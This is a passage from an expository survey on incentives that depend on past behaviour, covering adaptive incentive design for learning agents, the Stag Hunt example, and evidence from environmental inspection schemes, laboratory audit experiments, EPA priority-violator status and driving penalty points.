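The schemes so far are fixed before play begins, but a designer can also adjust incentives after seeing how agents respond. In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) did this in simulation with up to 2,000 self-interested agents, on problems such as traffic tolls and taxi positioning. The designer chooses a set of reward changes, lets the simulated agents learn until they reach an equilibrium, and scores the result. A search method then uses the scores to choose the next set. The rewards depend only on the current state and actions, so the finished scheme is memoryless.

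*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026) and *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) consider a designer who does not know the agents' preferences. The designer alternates between incentives chosen to learn these preferences from the agents' responses and incentives that look best on current estimates. The aim is to shrink the average shortfall, compared with a designer who knows the preferences, towards zero.

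Unlike a reward machine, such a designer uses past behaviour to improve its estimate of what agents want, not to determine whether they deserve punishment. Once the estimates settle, the incentive depends only on the agents' current actions. In the two-room game, a brief visit to b would again bring no lasting penalty.

*Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) treats the agents' learning process as the system to control. The designer knows the game but not how the agents update their strategies, and gets only one attempt with the real agents. Beforehand, the designer can simulate a finite list of possible learning rules and develop a plan that adapts to the agents' responses. The plan has to depend on history because the designer can learn which rule the agents follow only from their responses. The paper reports that such plans steer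 agents effectively in several environments.

Their introductory example is the Stag Hunt, in which two players choose between hunting and gathering. If both hunt, each gets 5, and if both gather, each gets 2. A player who hunts alone gets 0, while the other gets 4. Both hunting and both gathering are equilibria. If the other player hunts with probability p, hunting is better when

$$5p > 4p + 2(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

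Two learners that both start with a probability of hunting below 2/3 gradually learn to gather. A bonus of 3 for hunting makes hunting the better choice whatever the other player does, so both learn to hunt. Once both hunt with probability above 2/3, the designer can remove the bonus and they will continue to hunt.

### Equilibria that the learners never reach

In the Stag Hunt, every run of the experiment may end with both players hunting after the designer stops paying them. But both gathering is still an equilibrium, and players who started there would have no reason to leave. The designer has guided these learners to a good equilibrium without removing the bad one, so the experiment demonstrates only weak implementation, not strong implementation.

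An ordinary Q-learning robot, which usually discounts future rewards, would soon stop entering b if it received a state-based bonus of 6 in g. The experimenter would then record no safety violations after training. This would not contradict the impossibility proof, which concerns every optimal strategy of a player that maximises its mean payoff.

Small samples limit the conclusions further. In the best result of Manganaris and colleagues, the point robot avoided its forbidden region and reached its goal in all 80 test episodes. These episodes came from only five trained policies, so they were not fully independent. Even if they had been, a true failure rate of 3.7% would produce the same result one time in 20.

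With several agents, an experimenter can at least check whether the strategies found in training form an equilibrium. *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare* (2022) fixes the strategies of all but one agent, gives the remaining agent a reward machine for its own specification, and estimates how much that agent could gain by deviating. If no agent can gain more than a small amount, the strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

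Testing strong implementation would require a different search, for the worst equilibrium, because Najib and Perelli judge a scheme by that equilibrium. An experimenter could start the agents from strategies that violate the specification and test whether any agent gains by changing its strategy. One equilibrium that violates the specification is enough to show that the scheme fails. If the search finds none, the guarantee still needs a proof, because the search may have missed some equilibria.

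## Evidence from inspections and penalties for people and firms

Many regulators already use incentives that depend on a limited record of past behaviour. A factory with a recent violation gets more inspections than one with a clean record, and a driver with too many offences loses their licence. Economists have modelled such schemes since the 1980s, tested them on students and estimated their effects on factories and drivers.

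### Harrington's two groups

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, tried to explain why American firms mostly obeyed environmental rules even though inspections were rare and fines small. In his model, a regulator sorts firms into two groups by their past compliance and inspects group 2 more often. A firm moves from group 1 to group 2 when an inspector finds a violation, and it gets a chance to return when an inspector finds it complying.

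The groups are the two states of a machine that sets each firm's incentives. Unlike the reward machines for robots, it takes only inspection results as input, so it misses any violation that happens without an inspection. The numbers below are from the experiment in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006).

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
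|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if the inspector finds a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Next group after a violation found | 2 | 2 |
| Next group after compliance found | 1 | 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 2 |
| Next group without an inspection | 1 | 2 |

Suppose the law caps fines at 300 and obeying the rule costs a firm 200 per period. If a regulator without memory inspects the firm half the time, the expected fine is at most 0.5 × 300 = 150, so the firm always violates the rule.

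In group 2 the expected fine is also 150, but complying gives the firm a 45% chance of returning to group 1, where it can violate at an expected cost of 10 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, a firm that starts in group 2 expects a total cost of about 877 if it complies there and violates in group 1, compared with 1,500 if it always violates and 2,000 if it always complies. It therefore complies whenever it is in group 2. Economists call this extra incentive "leverage".

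Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the inspection probabilities, $F_1$ and $F_2$ for the fines, and $u$ for the probability that a firm found complying in group 2 returns to group 1. A firm complies in group 2 if its cost per period is below

$$p_2F_2 + \frac{\gamma\, p_2 u\,(p_2F_2 - p_1F_1)}{1-\gamma(1-p_1)}.$$

With the numbers in the table, this is 352.5, so a firm with a cost of 320 would comply in group 2. No memoryless fine of at most 300 could make that firm comply, even if it were inspected every period.

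Memory is necessary here only because the fine is capped. Without the cap, a fine just above 1,000 would deter the firm with a cost of 200 at an inspection rate of only 20%. In the two-room game, by contrast, no state-based reward was large enough to guarantee "never b".

The machine is also meant only to achieve a certain rate of compliance, so its punishments can be temporary. A temporary punishment cannot stop a player who maximises mean payoff from violating once, but it can change how often that player violates. In this example, the firm spends 0.45/(0.2 + 0.45), or 69%, of its time in group 1 in the long run, so it violates in 69% of periods and complies in 31%. Its long-run average cost is about 68 per period if it complies in group 2 and 150 if it never complies.

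### Partial and full compliance

A regulator could also get 31% compliance without memory. Each period, it would choose 31% of the firms at random, tell them they had been chosen, and inspect slightly more than two-thirds of them. The argument for using memory therefore depends on how many inspections it saves.

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) derives the two-group scheme that needs the fewest inspections. The regulator never inspects group 1, because firms there violate anyway. It moves firms to group 2 at random, and they can leave only when an inspector finds them complying. For a firm with a compliance cost of 200 and a maximum fine of 300, the schemes compare as follows.

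| Scheme that produces 31% compliance | Inspections per 100 firms per period |
|---|---|
| Lottery without memory | 21 |
| Harrington's groups, numbers from the experiment | 29 |
| Harrington's groups, most efficient numbers | 16 |
| Friesen's groups | 9 |

Cason and Gangadharan chose their parameter values to give participants clear incentives, not to reduce the number of inspections. Friesen's scheme fails when the target compliance rate or the cost of compliance is too high, because it would then require probabilities outside the range 0 to 1.

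Friesen shows that sorting firms this way has no advantage if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies pays 200 per period in either group, so it loses nothing by moving to group 2. The expected fine in group 1 alone must then exceed the cost of compliance, as it would have to without memory. Harrington's machine therefore cannot strongly implement "never violate" in the example.

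A different machine can do this with the same cap. Suppose the regulator inspects 20% of the time, fines the first violation it finds 300, and then charges the firm 300 every period forever, whatever the firm does. A firm that violates until it is caught expects a total cost of 2,143, compared with 2,000 for one that always complies. Complying is also cheaper than violating just once. The crucial difference is that returning to compliance does not end the charges.

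Regulators have good reasons not to mark violators permanently. Cason and Gangadharan describe an earlier model by Greenberg with a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can leave. This group can greatly reduce violations, but if inspectors sometimes mistake a complying firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up there and the regulator has to inspect all of them every period. A permanent "marked" state creates the same problem for the robot that occasionally slips.

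Even the modest version of Harrington's result depends on the strong assumptions that all firms are identical and that their compliance costs are known. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that the result may not hold when these assumptions fail. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for high compliance under weak penalties: an agency may tolerate violations in some contexts in exchange for more compliance in others. High compliance alone therefore does not show that firms are responding to incentives that depend on their past violations.

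### Audit experiments with students

In a laboratory, researchers can see every violation, including those that no inspector finds. Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) compared Harrington's and Friesen's schemes with simple random auditing, using a single compliance cost and neutral labels ("Option A" and "Option B"). According to Cason and Gangadharan, there was a trade-off in the experiment between high compliance and few inspections. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's scheme, participants complied 12% of the time in group 1 and 75% in group 2, where the model predicts 0% and 100%.

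Cason and Gangadharan studied Harrington's scheme in more detail with 114 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each student chose between "comply" and "violate" 61 times, over seven sequences with different costs and values of $u$. After every period, the sequence had a 90% chance of continuing, which gives the same incentives as a discount factor of 0.9. Participants earned a median of $12.75.

The most useful comparison for the theory varies only the chance that a complying participant leaves group 2. Inspections and fines stay the same, so any difference in behaviour in that group must come from what participants expect to happen later.

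| Compliance cost | Violations in group 2, u = 0.1 | Model | Violations in group 2, u = 0.9 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| 200 | 49% | 100% | 37% | 0% |
| 375 | 81% | 100% | 64% | 100% |

At every cost, participants violated significantly less when compliance was more likely to get them out. At a cost of 200, the difference was 12 percentage points, or 18 in the last three sequences, when participants had more experience. This is good evidence that people respond to the scheme's memory, but the model predicts a difference of 100 points. At $u$ = 0.1, the model predicts no compliance, yet participants complied about half the time, so leverage cannot explain most of the compliance.

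Across both groups, participants with a compliance cost of 200 violated more often when exit was easier, in 70% of their choices when $u$ was 0.9 compared with 58% when it was 0.1. With the lower $u$, they made three-quarters of their choices in group 2, where inspections were more frequent and violations less common. This increased overall compliance but required about 43 inspections per 100 choices instead of 31.

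Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap between model and behaviour by mistakes that become rarer as they become more expensive. In their "noisy choice" model, a participant follows a policy with expected payoff $U_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{U_i/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{U_j/\mu}},$$

where a larger $\mu$ means more random choices. A single value, $\mu = 976$, fits all six main treatments to within 14 percentage points. For a cost of 100 and $u$ = 0.1, for example, always complying is worth 3,000, always violating 2,500, and complying only in group 2 about 3,125. The formula gives a violation rate of 22% in group 2, the same as the observed rate. Risk aversion did not improve the fit.

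This matters for anyone who designs incentives on the assumption that players choose optimally. The cheapest version of Harrington's scheme makes firms in group 2 only just prefer compliance, and the noisy choice model predicts that they would comply only about half the time. In a theorem about strong implementation, a loss of 1 unit counts the same as a loss of 1,000, but the students responded differently to small and large losses.

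How long the punishment lasts also matters. In a tax experiment by Alm and colleagues (1993), which Cason and Gangadharan summarize, some participants faced guaranteed audits of their future reports after being caught cheating, and others faced audits of their past reports. Participants complied less under future audits, which let them cheat until caught and then avoid further penalties by reporting honestly for the next two periods.

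### Priority violators under the Clean Air Act

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a much larger scheme of this kind for air pollution. A plant can be in compliance, a regular violator or a "high priority violator", and each step up brings more inspections and higher average fines. Plants become high priority violators through serious or repeated violations, and they can leave that status only after resolving every outstanding violation.

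A firm's penalty can depend on its history, as it did for one Texas oil refinery. In 2011, a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other compounds, and the refinery became a priority violator. In 2012, it had a minor release similar to earlier ones, but the fine was twice as high because of that status. The refinery returned to normal scrutiny in 2013 after two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

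Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the value of such a memory in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. Their data cover 107,705 plants in seven industries from 2007 to 2013. Plants complied in 95.6% of quarters, and 4.2% of plants were ever priority violators. Regular violators invested in pollution control in 4.9% of quarters and priority violators in 17.5%. These figures alone do not prove that priority status causes investment, since priority violators also have more to fix.

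Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing in pollution control against the inspections, fines and regulatory status it expects if it waits. They estimated these costs from the plants' decisions, then simulated fines that ignore a plant's history. In the simulation, pollution damages would be 164% higher if the EPA collected the same total in fines. To keep damages at their current level, it would have to collect 519% more.

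Much of the benefit of escalating fines comes from differences between plants that the regulator cannot observe. Plants that can invest cheaply do so while fines are still low, and the higher fines fall mainly on plants that delay investing. Making the fines escalate more steeply would add little. Doubling the fines for priority violators would reduce pollution damages by only 3.3% and raise total fines by 13%.

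These numbers are model estimates, since the EPA never stopped taking history into account. The simulations change the fines but keep the inspection policy and the rules for entering and leaving each status, so they measure the effect of only part of the system's memory. Blundell and colleagues also lack detailed pollution data for most observations. They can identify large investments but generally not small improvements in a plant's operations.

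An actual policy change supports the main conclusion. Blundell (2019) studied Florida after regulators unexpectedly raised penalties for priority violators. All the state's plants reduced emissions and improved compliance, and those with the highest expected compliance costs improved most. The result held in comparisons with plants in nearby states.

In Harrington's model, higher fines in group 2 would not lead any firm to comply in group 1. The broader response in Florida makes sense if priority status hurts even plants that behave well after receiving it. Blundell and colleagues support this explanation, estimating that the status itself hurts most plants, apart from fines and investment. Accidents may also contribute to the response, since a careful plant with a faulty valve can still become a priority violator.

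Liu and Yang (2014), in *High Priority Violation Policy and Targeting Enforcement*, report less favourable evidence. They found that priority violators responded less than other plants to additional enforcement, so concentrating resources on them is less efficient. They suggest that these plants may have high abatement costs or that regulators may not deal with them adequately. The two findings are compatible, because a threat can deter many plants from becoming priority violators while having little effect on those that do.

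The threat of penalties is also weaker if regulators do not carry it out. The Environmental Integrity Project (2022), an American advocacy group, counted 344 facilities where high priority violations had continued for at least three years, with no formal enforcement action recorded in the past five years. A state-based model would have moved these facilities to a harsher state and applied its penalties, but in practice the regulator sometimes only updates the record.

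### Penalty points for drivers

A penalty-point system for driving licences adds a record of offences to the usual fine. Each offence adds points, and a driver who reaches the limit loses the licence. Benedettini and Nicita (2011) describe the scheme as a system of warnings combined with specific enforcement against repeat offenders.

Offences may fall after penalty points are introduced because drivers become more careful as they approach the limit, or because the worst drivers are no longer on the road. Only the first is evidence that the incentive works. Greater care near the limit is hard to detect by comparing drivers, because careless drivers collect more points and may still commit more offences than others when they are close to the limit.

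In *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues derived how a driver's care should change with accumulated penalty points and with time, then tested these predictions with data from Quebec's public insurance plan. Quebec introduced points in 1978. Under the rules in force in 2008, points expired after two years, and drivers with 15 or more lost their licence. They found that drivers became more careful as they accumulated points. This is deterrence, because suspended drivers are already off the road and cannot respond in this way.

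*Group attitude and hybrid sanctions*, a study of 50,000 Italian drivers between 2003 and 2009, finds that some groups are deterred only after a critical number of offences. These drivers may see the first few offences as having little consequence. A scheme that starts to deter only after several violations fails a specification like "never speed", though it may still prevent many later violations.

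The effects on road safety do not seem to last. *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, summarizes a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which crashes, deaths and injuries initially fell by 15% to 20%, but the reduction was no longer evident after a year and a half. SWOV attributes this mainly to low or declining enforcement, which leaves drivers with little chance of getting caught.

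The Quebec rules show how much a points system depends on detection. If every offence carries two points, a driver reaches the limit of 15 after eight convictions within two years. Someone who commits one offence a week would lose the licence only if the police caught about one in 13. If they caught one in 1,000, the driver would be convicted about once every 19 years, and the points would expire long before the next conviction.
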